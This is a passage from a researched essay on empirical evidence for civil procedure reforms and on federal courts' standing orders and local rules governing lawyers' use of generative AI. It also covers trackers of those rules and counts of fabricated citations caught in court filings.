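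The Center mailed questionnaires to 2,000 lawyers in 1,000 cases that had closed in the last quarter of 1996. It left out kinds of case that rarely involve discovery, such as Social Security appeals. It got 1,178 replies, a response rate of 59 percent. Each lawyer answered questions about one particular case, which gives better evidence than asking for general opinions. Those who had used disclosure gave these answers about its effects:

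| Outcome in the lawyer's own case | Intended effect | No effect | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's litigation expenses | 39% lower | 45% | 16% higher |
| Time to disposition | 32% shorter | 62% | 7% longer |
| Amount of discovery | 43% less | 47% | 10% more |
| Number of discovery disputes | 33% fewer | 62% | 5% more |
| Prospects of settlement | 36% better | 59% | 6% worse |
| Fairness of the procedure | 37% fairer | 54% | 9% less fair |

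Disclosure rarely replaced ordinary discovery, since 89 percent of the lawyers who used it went on to other discovery. It also worked less well in big, complicated or bitter cases. Among lawyers in contentious cases, 29 percent thought it had raised their client's expenses, compared with 14 percent in other cases.

The researchers then tested these impressions with a statistical model that controlled for the money at stake, the complexity of the case and other features. Using dates from court records, they confirmed that cases with disclosure ended sooner. They found no link between disclosure and cost, but warned that a real relationship might not show up in data based on lawyers' memories.

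RAND had found that compulsory disclosure did not significantly change case length or lawyers' hours. The two results on time may differ because the Center's model included whether disclosure had happened in each case. Lawyers who get along with their opponents are probably more likely to exchange information and to finish quickly, so some of the time saved may be due to cooperation between the lawyers rather than disclosure.

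Practice within a district also often differed from its official position. In districts that did not require disclosure, 35 percent of the lawyers had used it anyway, and in districts that followed the national rule, 27 percent had not. Willging and colleagues suspected that individual judges in the opt-out districts were ordering disclosure.

This makes any effect of the rule hard to see. Suppose disclosure shortened every case where it occurred by two months. It occurred in 73 percent of cases in one group of districts and 35 percent in the other, so the groups' average case lengths would differ by only about three weeks. A researcher who sorted districts by their local rules could easily mistake that for no effect.

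### Why the opt-out ended

The survey also asked how much trouble the differences between districts caused. Thirty percent of the lawyers had no opinion, and most of those practiced mainly in one district. Among the others, 44 percent said the differences created moderate problems and 16 percent said they created serious ones. Lawyers who practiced in four or more districts were more likely to call the problems serious, but they still more often called them moderate. Differences between judges in the same district bothered lawyers much less, and only 6 percent reported serious problems.

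These figures give some idea of the size of the "tax on national practitioners" that one of Clopton and Levy's interviewees complained about. For disclosure, the burden was mostly moderate and fell on a minority of lawyers. The survey did not measure it in hours or dollars.

About two-thirds of the lawyers wanted a uniform rule, but they disagreed about which one. Forty-one percent wanted disclosure required everywhere, 27 percent wanted a national ban on requiring it, and 30 percent wanted districts to go on choosing. Among lawyers who had used disclosure in the sampled case, 52 percent wanted it required everywhere, compared with 28 percent of those who had not. Views also varied with firm size. Solo practitioners favored universal disclosure by 52 percent to 20, while in firms of fifty or more lawyers, 39 percent wanted disclosure requirements banned and 30 percent wanted disclosure required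 everywhere.

The amendment that took effect in December 2000 barred districts from exempting themselves from the national disclosure duty or changing it. The committee's note added that judges could not do so by standing order either, though they still could by an order in a particular case. The committee said that many lawyers had trouble with practices that differed between districts. It noted that in the Center's survey a uniform disclosure rule came second among the changes lawyers thought would cut expenses. It also described uniformity as a central purpose of national rules.

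The committee also narrowed the duty, requiring a party to disclose only the witnesses and documents that it might use to support its own side. It exempted several kinds of case, including suits by prisoners without lawyers. The local rulemaker who suspected that any single national rule would suit the large firms was partly right, because disclosure survived but defendants no longer had to volunteer damaging documents.

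The opt-out years had given the committee decent evidence that lawyers disliked the patchwork of local rules, but the evidence for the particular rule it adopted was weaker. Many of the favorable answers in 1997 came from lawyers working under the broad duty of 1993, and nobody had shown that the narrower duty would keep the same benefits.

### Calling the judge first

A lawyer who thinks the other side is withholding documents can file a motion to compel. The opponent files a response, and the judge may rule weeks later. Some judges began telling lawyers to call or write to them before filing a motion, so that they could settle the dispute in a short conversation. The practice spread from judge to judge, and some districts put it in their local rules. In the Southern District of New York, for example, a lawyer must request an informal conference before the court will hear a discovery motion.

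Since 2015, Rule 16(b) has expressly allowed a judge's scheduling order, which sets the timetable for a case, to require such a conference. The committee reported in its note that many judges found the conferences an efficient way to resolve most discovery disputes without the delay of a formal motion, but it left each judge to decide whether to require them.

Judges' experience was the main support for this change. Lawyers liked the general idea too. In the 1997 survey, 54 percent thought that making judges more available to resolve discovery disputes would reduce expenses in civil cases, a larger share than for any other reform. But only 18 percent thought it would have reduced expenses in the case they had just finished. Willging and colleagues also found no connection between judges' case management and the length or cost of a case, though they did not test pre-motion conferences separately.

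This is thin evidence by RAND's standards, but a mistake would have done little harm. A judge can usually tell by the end of a call whether it has resolved the dispute, and can stop requiring calls if they waste time. A judge who requires AI certificates has no similar way to tell whether they work, because an invented case can go unnoticed.

The national rule let judges keep different requirements but made those requirements easier to find. A lawyer can learn of a judge's requirement from the scheduling order instead of searching the judge's web page. The order also gives the actual notice that Rule 83 requires.

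### The Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot

Brooke Coleman, a law professor at Seattle University, reviewed the history of earlier discovery reforms in a paper summarized by the American Constitution Society (ACS, 2018). Plaintiffs' and defense lawyers disagreed about what was wrong with the reforms, but they often agreed that the committee had no empirical evidence to justify them. Coleman thought two new pilot projects offered some hope.

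One of them was the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot, which began in the District of Arizona in May 2017 and in the Northern District of Illinois a month later. For three years, the participating judges applied a standing order that the Judicial Conference had approved. Before any other discovery, the parties had to answer a fixed set of requests by naming people with relevant knowledge, identifying relevant documents, and setting out the facts and legal theories behind their claims or defenses. They had to include unfavorable information whether or not they planned to use it, and they could not agree to skip the process. The pilot restored, in a stronger form, the duty that the committee had cut back in 2000.

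Arizona was a natural place for the pilot, because its state courts already required similar disclosures. The Federal Judicial Center prepared a checklist, a users' manual and two videos, one of them a panel discussion by Arizona state judges and lawyers who had worked under such a system. But lawyers find a procedure easier to follow when they already know it, so a pilot in Arizona probably understates the burden the same rule would put on lawyers in states where it is new. Adding Illinois was a sensible way to guard against this.

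Finding fair comparison cases was harder. Some Chicago judges did not join the pilot, so their cases could serve as a comparison, but the judges who did join were volunteers, a problem RAND's study had avoided. Lee and Cantone (2016), researchers at the Center, had raised this problem with an earlier pilot, in which some judges used standard discovery requests in employment suits. Cases in that pilot had different outcomes from the comparison cases, but Lee and Cantone cautioned against crediting the pilot, because cases were not randomly assigned and judges and districts had different habits. Some parties had also clearly put off the required exchange while they tried to settle.

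Comparing the new pilot's cases with older ones from the same district would have avoided the problem of volunteers. But the pilot ended in spring 2020, and many of its later cases were still open when the pandemic disrupted the courts.

*A Critical View of the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot Project* (Daly and Taticchi 2018) argued that the pilot did not comply with Rule 83, which requires local procedure to be consistent with the Federal Rules. The objection was serious because the 2000 amendment was meant to stop standing orders from expanding disclosure. To avoid this conflict, the pilot's order described its requests as court-ordered discovery and relied on judges' general power to manage their cases. If that is enough, a judge could avoid much of the uniformity adopted in 2000 by calling disclosure court-ordered discovery.

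The Center published Lee and Cantone's final report on the pilot in 2022, more than five years after the first pilot case. The civil rules committee had the pilot on its agenda for an oral report in October 2022. The written report followed in March 2023 as the last item on a long agenda, under the heading "update".

In May 2023 the committee sent its recommendations to the standing committee. According to EDRM, an electronic discovery organization, they were small amendments to Rules 12(a), 16(b)(3) and 26(f)(3), and the new rule on multidistrict litigation. None changed initial disclosure. The amendments to Rules 16 and 26 dealt with how lawyers describe documents they withhold as privileged.

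This pilot had the main things the opt-out years lacked, including fixed dates, a single text and an assigned evaluator. Even so, the final report took more than five years, and no rule followed. Leaving a rule unchanged can be a sound use of evidence, and a pilot that prevents a bad national rule is useful. But if committees studied AI with the same method, the software would change several times before the results came in.

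### A deadline that plaintiffs could avoid

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people, but the case can proceed that way only if the judge certifies the class. The federal court for the Central District of California required plaintiffs to ask for certification within 90 days of serving the complaint, unless the judge ordered otherwise. According to Class Law Group's *C.D. Cal.’s “90-Day Rule”*, the deadline dated from when the Federal Rules required judges to decide on certification "as soon as practicable". The national rule later changed to the looser "at an early practicable time", but the local deadline remained.

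Plaintiffs often need discovery to show that the class members' claims are alike, and 90 days is not long to get it. The Ninth Circuit's *ABS Entmt., Inc. v. CBS Corp* (2018) shows how strictly a judge could apply the rule. The owners of some sound recordings sued the broadcaster CBS in August 2015. Both sides asked for more time to take discovery on the class, and on November 17 the judge refused, finding no good cause. Two days later, on the last day to file, the judge refused another joint request without explanation. The owners still filed their motion on time, but the judge struck it on technical grounds unrelated to the deadline.

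The appeals court reversed and held that a fixed 90-day limit conflicted with the flexible national standard. Marder, Stortz and colleagues (2019), in *A 9th Circ. Shift On Timing For Class Cert. Motions*, noted that the same court had previously upheld the deadline. The decision was binding only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. Districts in Georgia, Texas and Florida had similar local rules, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Says Local Rule 90-Day Deadline to File Class Certification Motion* (2019).

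By then, plaintiffs' lawyers were avoiding the rule by filing in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. A company that does business throughout the state can often be sued in either district. The evidence for this is one judge's account to Clopton and Levy, not a count of filings, but the incentive is obvious, because a plaintiff who missed the deadline could lose the chance to represent a class.

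When cases move like this, a comparison of the two districts can be badly misleading. Suppose each district starts with 100 class actions. Half are simple and ready for a certification decision in 4 months, and half are hard and need 12, so both districts average 8 months. If the Central District adopts its deadline and 25 of its hard cases move to the Northern District, the Central District's average falls to 6.7 months and the Northern District's rises to 8.8. The deadline seems to have saved about two months, yet no case moved any faster. The error is so large because each departing case lowers one average and raises the other.

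A researcher can check for this by comparing the number and type of filings before and after the rule changed. Few plaintiffs would choose a different court just to avoid certifying that a lawyer had checked the citations, so court switching is probably a smaller problem for studies of AI rules than it was for studies of class actions.

### The abandoned rule on experiments

The Central District's deadline was struck down because it conflicted with a national rule, and Daly and Taticchi made a similar objection to the discovery pilot. Anyone who wants to test a change to the Federal Rules faces this problem, because a test usually departs from the current rule somewhere, and Rule 83 forbids that.

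In 1991, the civil rules committee published a draft amendment to Rule 83 that would have let a district, with the Judicial Conference's approval, adopt for up to five years an experimental local rule that conflicted with the Federal Rules. The committee later dropped the idea. The 1995 amendment to Rule 83 gave people more protection against unfamiliar local requirements and did not mention experiments.

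Outside approval and an expiry date would have made local experiments more orderly than the disclosure opt-outs, which had neither. But the districts were already writing their own plans under the Civil Justice Reform Act, and critics thought that federal procedure was fragmenting. Congress might also have had to authorize the exception, as it had authorized the ten pilot districts in 1990, because the statute that lets district courts make local rules requires them to be consistent with the national ones. Even if the experiments were lawful, little could have been learned from them unless someone also arranged a comparison and paid for the study.

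Judges probably don't need such permission for most AI rules, which add a certificate or a disclosure to duties that lawyers already have under Rule 11. They would need it to test a change to Rule 11 itself, such as dropping the 21-day grace period for fabricated citations to see whether lawyers check their briefs more carefully.

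## Federal judges' and districts' rules on AI since 2023

On May 30, 2023, five days after Steven Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had supplied his cases in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas announced the first rule on generative AI from a federal judge. Everyone appearing before him had to file a certificate attesting either that AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted, using print reporters (bound volumes of court decisions) or traditional legal databases. If a party filed no certificate, Starr would strike its papers, removing them from the case.

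Starr's reasons were that AI programs "make stuff up" and that, unlike lawyers, they have sworn no oath to put aside their biases. He thought them useful for form divorces and discovery requests but not for legal briefing, though a party who disagreed could ask for permission and explain why.

The certificate's wording changed early on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, quotes a version about an existing filing, which certified either that AI had drafted none of it or that a human had checked the result. The later text is a promise about every future filing. The court's template, *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, also lists what the human must check, including "paraphrased assertions". Signing once per case is a light burden, but a lawyer signs before writing any briefs and may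 have forgotten the promise by the time a fake case turns up in one.

Within nine days, three more judges had issued AI orders, each with a different aim. Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia covered every kind of AI, generative or not, and required filers who used it to certify that they had verified each citation. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago required parties to disclose which tool they had used, and relied on Rule 11 for accuracy. Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade, which hears customs and trade disputes, was concerned about confidentiality, so he required filers to identify the passages AI had drafted and certify that they had not exposed confidential business information. That November, Hulle (2023), in *AI Standing Orders Proliferate as Federal Courts Forge Own Paths*, reported on a review of 196 federal court websites. At least 14 courts had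 published guidance on AI, and most judges had written their own version instead of copying a colleague's.

### What the rules demand

The strictest AI rules are bans, such as the one Judge Michael Newman of Dayton, Ohio, has had since July 2023. Under Newman's *Standing Order Governing Civil Cases* (2023), no lawyer or self-represented litigant may use AI "in the preparation of any filing submitted to the Court". Newman may strike the paper, fine the filer, hold the filer in contempt or dismiss the lawsuit. Anyone who discovers that either side has used AI must tell the court immediately. The order exempts legal search engines such as Westlaw, internet search engines such as Google and, since a revision in August 2025, Microsoft Word and similar products. In the revision, Newman also explained that the ban is meant to prevent false citations, not to stop people from using AI tools. A lawyer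 who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph therefore breaks the rule even if this adds no false citations.

Judge Christopher Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio uses nearly the same words. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois forbids parties to draft their memoranda with AI or cite it as authority. In 2023, on its web page for self-represented litigants, the Eastern District of Missouri banned AI-drafted filings. The guidance did not apply the ban to lawyers.

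The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas adopted an AI disclosure rule for all its judges after a period of public comment, and it took effect on September 3, 2024. Rule 7.2(f), set out in the court's *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), requires a party who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page under a set heading. The judge may then ask which parts were prepared with it. The party does not have to state that anyone checked the brief. The rule names no penalty, but anyone who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using" generative AI. A party who used it and omits the disclosure therefore makes a false statement to the court.

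Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer in October 2025 for not disclosing his use of generative AI, in a case with no fake citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025), the lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare parts of his client's sworn declaration, including generated "quotations". Kinkeade ordered him to pay what the other side had spent on its reply and to take two hours of classes on AI. He also found a violation of Rule 11 because no evidence supported the generated facts, so the disclosure rule was an additional ground for a sanction he could have imposed without it.

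A verification rule makes filers certify that they checked the contents of a filing, whatever tool they used. The Western District of North Carolina combines such a rule with a partial ban on AI, in an order that seven of its judges signed on June 18, 2024. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order bars filers from using AI for research, except the AI built into Westlaw, Lexis, Fastcase and Bloomberg, and requires them to certify that they have verified every statement and citation. In August 2026, a plaintiff there had to explain why the court should not sanction her over AI, and apologized for inadvertently leaving out the certificate (EDRM, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, 2026).

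Many orders require filers to disclose AI use and to verify only what AI wrote. In February 2024 Judge S. Kato Crews of the District of Colorado began requiring a certificate with motions to dismiss, motions for summary judgment and all other opposed motions. The filer must state either that AI drafted no portion of the paper or that a person reviewed any AI-drafted language, even if someone had since edited it. Crews strikes papers that lack the certificate. His colleague Nina Wang has required every filing since December 1, 2025 to say whether the filer used generative AI (Wang, 2025, *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings*). A judge in the Northern District of Georgia requires filers to name the tool and certify "under penalty of perjury" that they reviewed the document independently.

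Some judges merely remind lawyers of duties they already have. In a standing order titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Judge Iain Johnston of the Northern District of Illinois wrote that many standing orders are "terse reminders" to follow the law and that a reasonable AI order would be one of them. Under his order, anyone who uses AI must comply with Rule 11 in filings and with Rule 26(g), which imposes a similar duty, in discovery papers. The order requires no certificate or disclosure and adds no penalty of its own.

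Other courts have chosen not to issue standing orders on AI. The Eastern District of Virginia has none, either district-wide or from individual judges. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the court's Alexandria division did not plan to issue any, though lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026). Yet the district's judges do regulate AI in individual cases. In January and February 2024, four of them put nearly identical clauses into case orders, requiring parties who used AI to disclose it and to certify that they had reviewed all citations. One of the four, M. Hannah Lauck, is now the chief judge. A case order reaches the parties directly, but lawyers who have not yet filed a case cannot easily find out what will apply to them.

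The differences among courts' AI rules matter even for a careful lawyer, such as one who asks ChatGPT to tighten the wording of a finished brief and then looks up every citation in Westlaw.

| Court or judge | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|
| Newman, Southern District of Ohio | Discard the edits, because the ban covers any use in preparing a filing |
| Western District of North Carolina | Certify the checking; the ban covers research, so the edits are probably allowed |
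| Judge in the Northern District of Georgia | Name ChatGPT and certify the review under penalty of perjury |
| Wang, District of Colorado | Include a certificate on AI use |
| Northern District of Texas | Disclose the use on the first page |
| Johnston, Northern District of Illinois | Nothing beyond Rule 11 |
| Eastern District of Virginia | Nothing, unless an order in the case requires it |

### Counting the rules

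Trackers of AI rules give very different totals because they count different things. Law360, a legal news service, lists only orders by federal judges in *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2024 it listed 23, from about 2 percent of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges. The orders ran from one line to several pages, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, and more than a third dated from the three months in which *Mata* made the news.

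Since January 2024, Ropes & Gray has kept a much broader list, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, which covers state as well as federal courts and includes rulings in particular cases. One entry can fall into several categories.

| Category in the Ropes & Gray tracker | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to AI used for filings or drafting | 688 | 874 |
| Suggests cautious use of AI | 357 | 479 |
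| Requires disclosure or verification | 145 | 190 |
| Consequences for lawyers or law firms | 159 | 190 |
| Consequences for parties | 108 | 141 |
| Prohibits use of AI | 5 | 5 |

The total of 874 includes more than AI rules, as Ropes & Gray's North Carolina list shows. Its four entries through September 2025 were a state appeals court's decision dismissing the appeal of a defendant whose brief cited nonexistent cases, a federal judge's ruling on one motion, a state trial judge's administrative order, and an order from the Western District. Only the Western District's order was a federal AI rule, and it counted once although seven judges had signed it. Much of the growth in 2026 probably comes from rulings on bad filings. The number of federal disclosure and verification rules is probably well below 190, since that figure includes state courts, though the tracker may also have missed some.

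Two other trackers differ in what they include. eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of AI Use in Courts* (2024) describes a Duke University law school tracker that covers court orders, local rules and guidelines from the United States and other countries. Harvard law student Elizabeth Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* leaves out decisions in particular cases but includes guidance for judges and their staff. An AI agent updates it weekly, and Guo checks samples of the agent's work.

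The number of bans stayed at five, while every other category in the table grew by a fifth to a third. Judges who write new rules mostly allow AI, with conditions.

### Withdrawals and amendments

Magistrate Judge Fuentes, one of the first four judges to issue an AI order, withdrew it in 2024, almost a year after issuing it. He told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that the order was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. Other judges, including Wang in Colorado, were still adopting orders well after that, so lawyers cannot assume that the rules are disappearing as the profession gets used to the software.

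Since December 2023, the Eastern District of Texas's Local Rule CV-11(g) had required self-represented litigants to review and verify any computer-generated content in their filings. In October 2025 the court announced that, after a comment period, it would extend the duty to "all litigants" from December 1. The judges explained that they had seen "an increasing number of filings" from people who had not checked what AI produced, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). A separate local rule on standards of practice already required lawyers to review and verify such content, so the amendment mostly repeated that duty in a more prominent place.

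Changes in software led to some revisions. Newman's ban has always exempted internet search engines, as did what appears to be an earlier version of an order by Magistrate Judge Jonathan Greenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. After Google and Bing began putting AI-written summaries above their search results, Greenberg banned the use of those summaries in *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel*. A lawyer who reads one while preparing a brief may therefore violate Greenberg's order, even though Newman, also a judge in Ohio, expressly exempts search engines.

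Most earlier AI rules covered only written filings, but the most recent change concerns speech in court. On November 30, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois described a hearing in an employment case at which a lawyer had consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all her questions. She wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court". The lawyer said he had used it responsibly. Davis (2026) reported in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that she did not sanction him but changed her courtroom guidelines to bar the use of AI while presenting arguments at a hearing or trial.

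None of these judges cited measured results. Fuentes relied on his own view of what was necessary, Rosenstengel on one hearing, and the Eastern District of Texas on an impression that bad filings were increasing. Snell & Wilmer's account gives no figure for that increase. These are ordinary reasons for a judge to act, but they do not show other courts whether the old rule had worked or the new one will.

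A disclosure rule may reveal little about AI use, even to the judge who wrote it. Berman reports in *Should Courts Use Standing Orders or Local Rules to Address A.I.?* that, some months after issuing his order, Vaden said he had received no notices of AI use but believed lawyers were following the order. The lack of notices could mean that no one used AI, that some lawyers used it without disclosing it, or that some had never seen the order.

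The wording of a rule affects what researchers can count later. In the Northern District of Texas, a researcher could search briefs for the required heading and count the admissions, but a brief without the heading might come from a lawyer who had never heard of the rule. Wang's certificate gives a better record because every filer must answer yes or no, so a researcher can tell when a certificate is missing. It also takes more work, since even lawyers who never use AI must include it. Some rules are also hard to date. Greenberg's order is an undated form with blanks for the case name, and the court's page gives no date for Johnston's.

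Judges also leave orders in place while the technology changes. In an interview article that Berman summarizes, one judge said his order had a "shelf life" because the software would improve. But Starr's certificate, Newman's ban and the Northern District of Texas's rule have no expiry date. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of that district adopted Starr's text in late 2023 and still had it in April 2026, when Yeary, a litigator, quoted it in a survey of AI orders on the Drug and Device Law blog. The text warns of AI platforms "in their current states", a phrase Starr wrote in May 2023.

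### The burden on filers

Lawyers often cannot tell what counts as AI. Two former judges complained that Baylson's order, on its face, required lawyers to report innocuous programs like the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders still confuse AI in general with generative AI. The Northern District of Texas has a better definition, which covers tools that learn from a large database of examples and generate new content in response to a prompt. But it leaves unclear what it means to prepare a brief "using" one. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* quotes Carolyn Elefant's comment on a certificate that the Fifth Circuit considered and dropped. Elefant asked whether lawyers have used generative AI if they consider the computer's suggested wording and reject it, or keep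 only a few of its words after later edits.

Courts have decided case by case what these rules cover. In December 2024 a federal judge in Dallas held that the Texas disclosure rule covered only briefs, so a self-represented plaintiff could not have broken it by using AI to write his complaint (Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024)). Judge Kinkeade later applied the rule to a lawyer who had used ChatGPT on a client's declaration, which he treated as part of the briefing.

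In November 2023 all four judges of the District of Hawaii signed a general order that avoids some of these problems. It covers "unverified sources", which include AI-generated briefs and briefs bought from people who did not write them for the case. Filers must declare that they relied on such a source and confirm that the material is not fictitious, but no declaration is necessary if every source can be found on a standard service such as Westlaw. This ties the duty to the risk of a fake citation, so the lawyer in the earlier example, who checked everything in Westlaw, would probably not need to file a declaration.

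Duties also vary within a single district. In the Southern District of Ohio, Newman forbids AI in filings, while a colleague's *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets conditions for its use. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that the chance of making a mistake "becomes huge" if every judge has a tailor-made order. Berman, a Maryland litigator, pointed out that much of the work on a case happens before filing, when lawyers do not know which judge they will get. A plaintiff's lawyer in Ohio could draft a complaint with AI and learn only after filing that the case has gone to Newman. Under Newman's order, lawyers in his cases "are charged with knowledge" of its requirements, though Rule 83 probably protects a lawyer who had no actual notice of them.

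Magistrate Judge Peter Kang and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, both of the Northern District of California, have ordered lawyers to keep the prompts they give to AI tools. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and the work-product doctrine normally shields such preparation from the other side. Maura Grossman, who teaches law in Toronto, predicted that lawyers would respond by avoiding the tools altogether. She also objected that Martínez-Olguín requires the lead trial lawyer to personally verify AI-generated content, a job that someone else usually does in a large case.

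Opponents can exploit the certificates too. Yeary, who called the orders a "patchwork", advised lawyers to read the other side's certificates for grounds to challenge its filings. That had already happened in North Carolina. In *Mayar v. Department of State* (2025), two plaintiffs without a lawyer used AI to translate parts of an emergency motion into English, and the government asked the court to strike the motion because they had not attached the certificate. Ropes & Gray reports that Judge Kenneth Bell refused, writing that the certificate exists to protect the court from fictitious citations and not as a "sword" against people unfamiliar with the local rules and the English language. The plaintiffs still had to respond to the government's request.

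Self-represented litigants have the most to lose from a ban. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school told Law360 that bans take away a valuable resource from people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He suggested that judges check these litigants' citations themselves with the courts' existing research tools. In *Whaley v. Experian*, Newman enforced his ban against a self-represented plaintiff who admitted using AI to prepare filings that contained invented cases. He dismissed the suit on its merits and reminded the parties that they could not use AI "for any purpose" in filings before him (The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI*). Greenberg bans AI and also requires litigants to disclose any help from lawyers who have not appeared in the case.

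Guo notes that the exemptions for Westlaw and Lexis may disadvantage litigants without access to those platforms. In the Western District of North Carolina, a large firm is allowed to research with Westlaw's AI, but a solo lawyer who relies on a cheaper AI tool cannot use it for research. The rule is hardest on lawyers in Schwartz's position, though it may also push them toward safer tools if they can afford them.

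No one seems to have measured these burdens in hours. The paperwork itself is probably small. If finding, reading and following an AI order took half an hour, it would add 1 percent to the 50 hours the median lawyer in RAND's data spent on a general civil case. Checking citations takes longer, but Rule 11 already requires it. The larger burdens are likely to be sanctions for honest mistakes and the time lawyers lose by avoiding a useful tool. Neither would be included in a count of compliance hours.

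### The judges' defense and the case against individual orders

Judges who wrote these orders mostly defend them as education. Kang told Law360 that lawyers caught with fake citations kept arguing that they hadn't known AI could invent cases, and he wanted to teach lawyers and self-represented litigants the risks. He also hoped to show the public that courts were aware of the problem. Another judge, in the interviews Berman cites, said that he already had "the pound of cure", his power to sanction lawyers, and wanted "the ounce of prevention". Judge Gene Pratter of Philadelphia, who wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game", compared her AI order to her rule that self-represented litigants must disclose help from a lawyer who has not appeared in the case.

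The educational argument has some force. A lawyer who has read Kang's order cannot plausibly claim ignorance, which could make it easier for a judge to find the bad faith that a sanction under Rule 11 sometimes requires. But the lawyers least likely to know about fake citations are also the least likely to read a standing order on a judge's web page. A certificate that lawyers must attach to every filing reaches more of them, but it also inconveniences everyone else. Judges can also teach lawyers about the risk without banning AI or requiring a log of prompts or a list of AI-drafted passages.

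Grossman and colleagues opposed individual orders in their 2023 article, which Johnston cited in his reminder, but called the impulse behind them understandable and even commendable. If a court must act, they preferred a local rule, because publishing a draft lets lawyers and other judges point out unintended consequences. Grimm said that when a judge "shoots out an order", no one has had a chance to ask whether it is needed. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas agreed that judges should not issue such orders and objected to the anti-technology tone of some of them. In *Are We Choking the Golden Goose?*, retired judge Artigliere worried that overbroad rules would stigmatize useful tools.

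Defenders of standing orders reply that a judge can issue and amend one quickly, but a district court can also act quickly if its rules allow it. Berman points out that the District of Maryland's rules let the court adopt an urgent local rule at once and take public comments later. A court could correct a bad rule this way and still apply the same text in every judge's cases.

Judges may keep their own AI orders after their district adopts a rule. The Northern District of Texas followed the recommendation of Grossman and colleagues by taking public comment and adopting one rule for the whole court. Yet Judge Kacsmaryk kept his certificate requirement, and a magistrate judge in Dallas issued a separate *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* in a 2025 case. In April 2025, a judge in the Eastern District of Texas issued an AI order in addition to that district's local rules.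 Lawyers in both districts still have to check each judge's requirements as well as the local rules.

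## Have the AI rules reduced fabricated citations?

No published study appears to compare fabricated citations in courts that have an AI rule with those in courts that don't. Researchers have counted cases where a judge or opponent caught a fake and tested how often AI models invent citations, but nobody has compared these figures with the dates of the rules. Still, in June 2026 Ryan Walter argued in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working", pointing to the number of fakes that courts and opposing lawyers keep catching.

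### The counts

Most published totals come from a public database of court decisions about AI errors run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases in the United States and dozens of other countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

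Charlotin's database tracks court decisions rather than filings. It normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-made material, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation. A fake citation is therefore counted only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his helpers finds the decision.

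The number of new cases rose for a long time, then began to fall in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. Charlotin was then adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and doubts the problem was ever major.

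Some of the fall may be due to decisions reaching the database late. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, but the whole database had held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so roughly a quarter of the older decisions were added after that year ended. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 16 percent more cases to match the second. The fourth-quarter drop looks too steep for late additions alone to explain, but it is based on less than two months of decisions.

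The totals differ even for one country in one week. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's American cases with the decisions that Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial research services, mark with a warning about suspect citations.

| Source, June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
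| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three roughly agree on federal courts. For state courts, Charlotin lists more than twice as many cases as Westlaw, so a comparison of state rules would depend heavily on the choice of tracker. Walter's article, from the same week, gives more than 1,500 instances in the United States. That figure may be a worldwide total or may count several incidents in one case separately.

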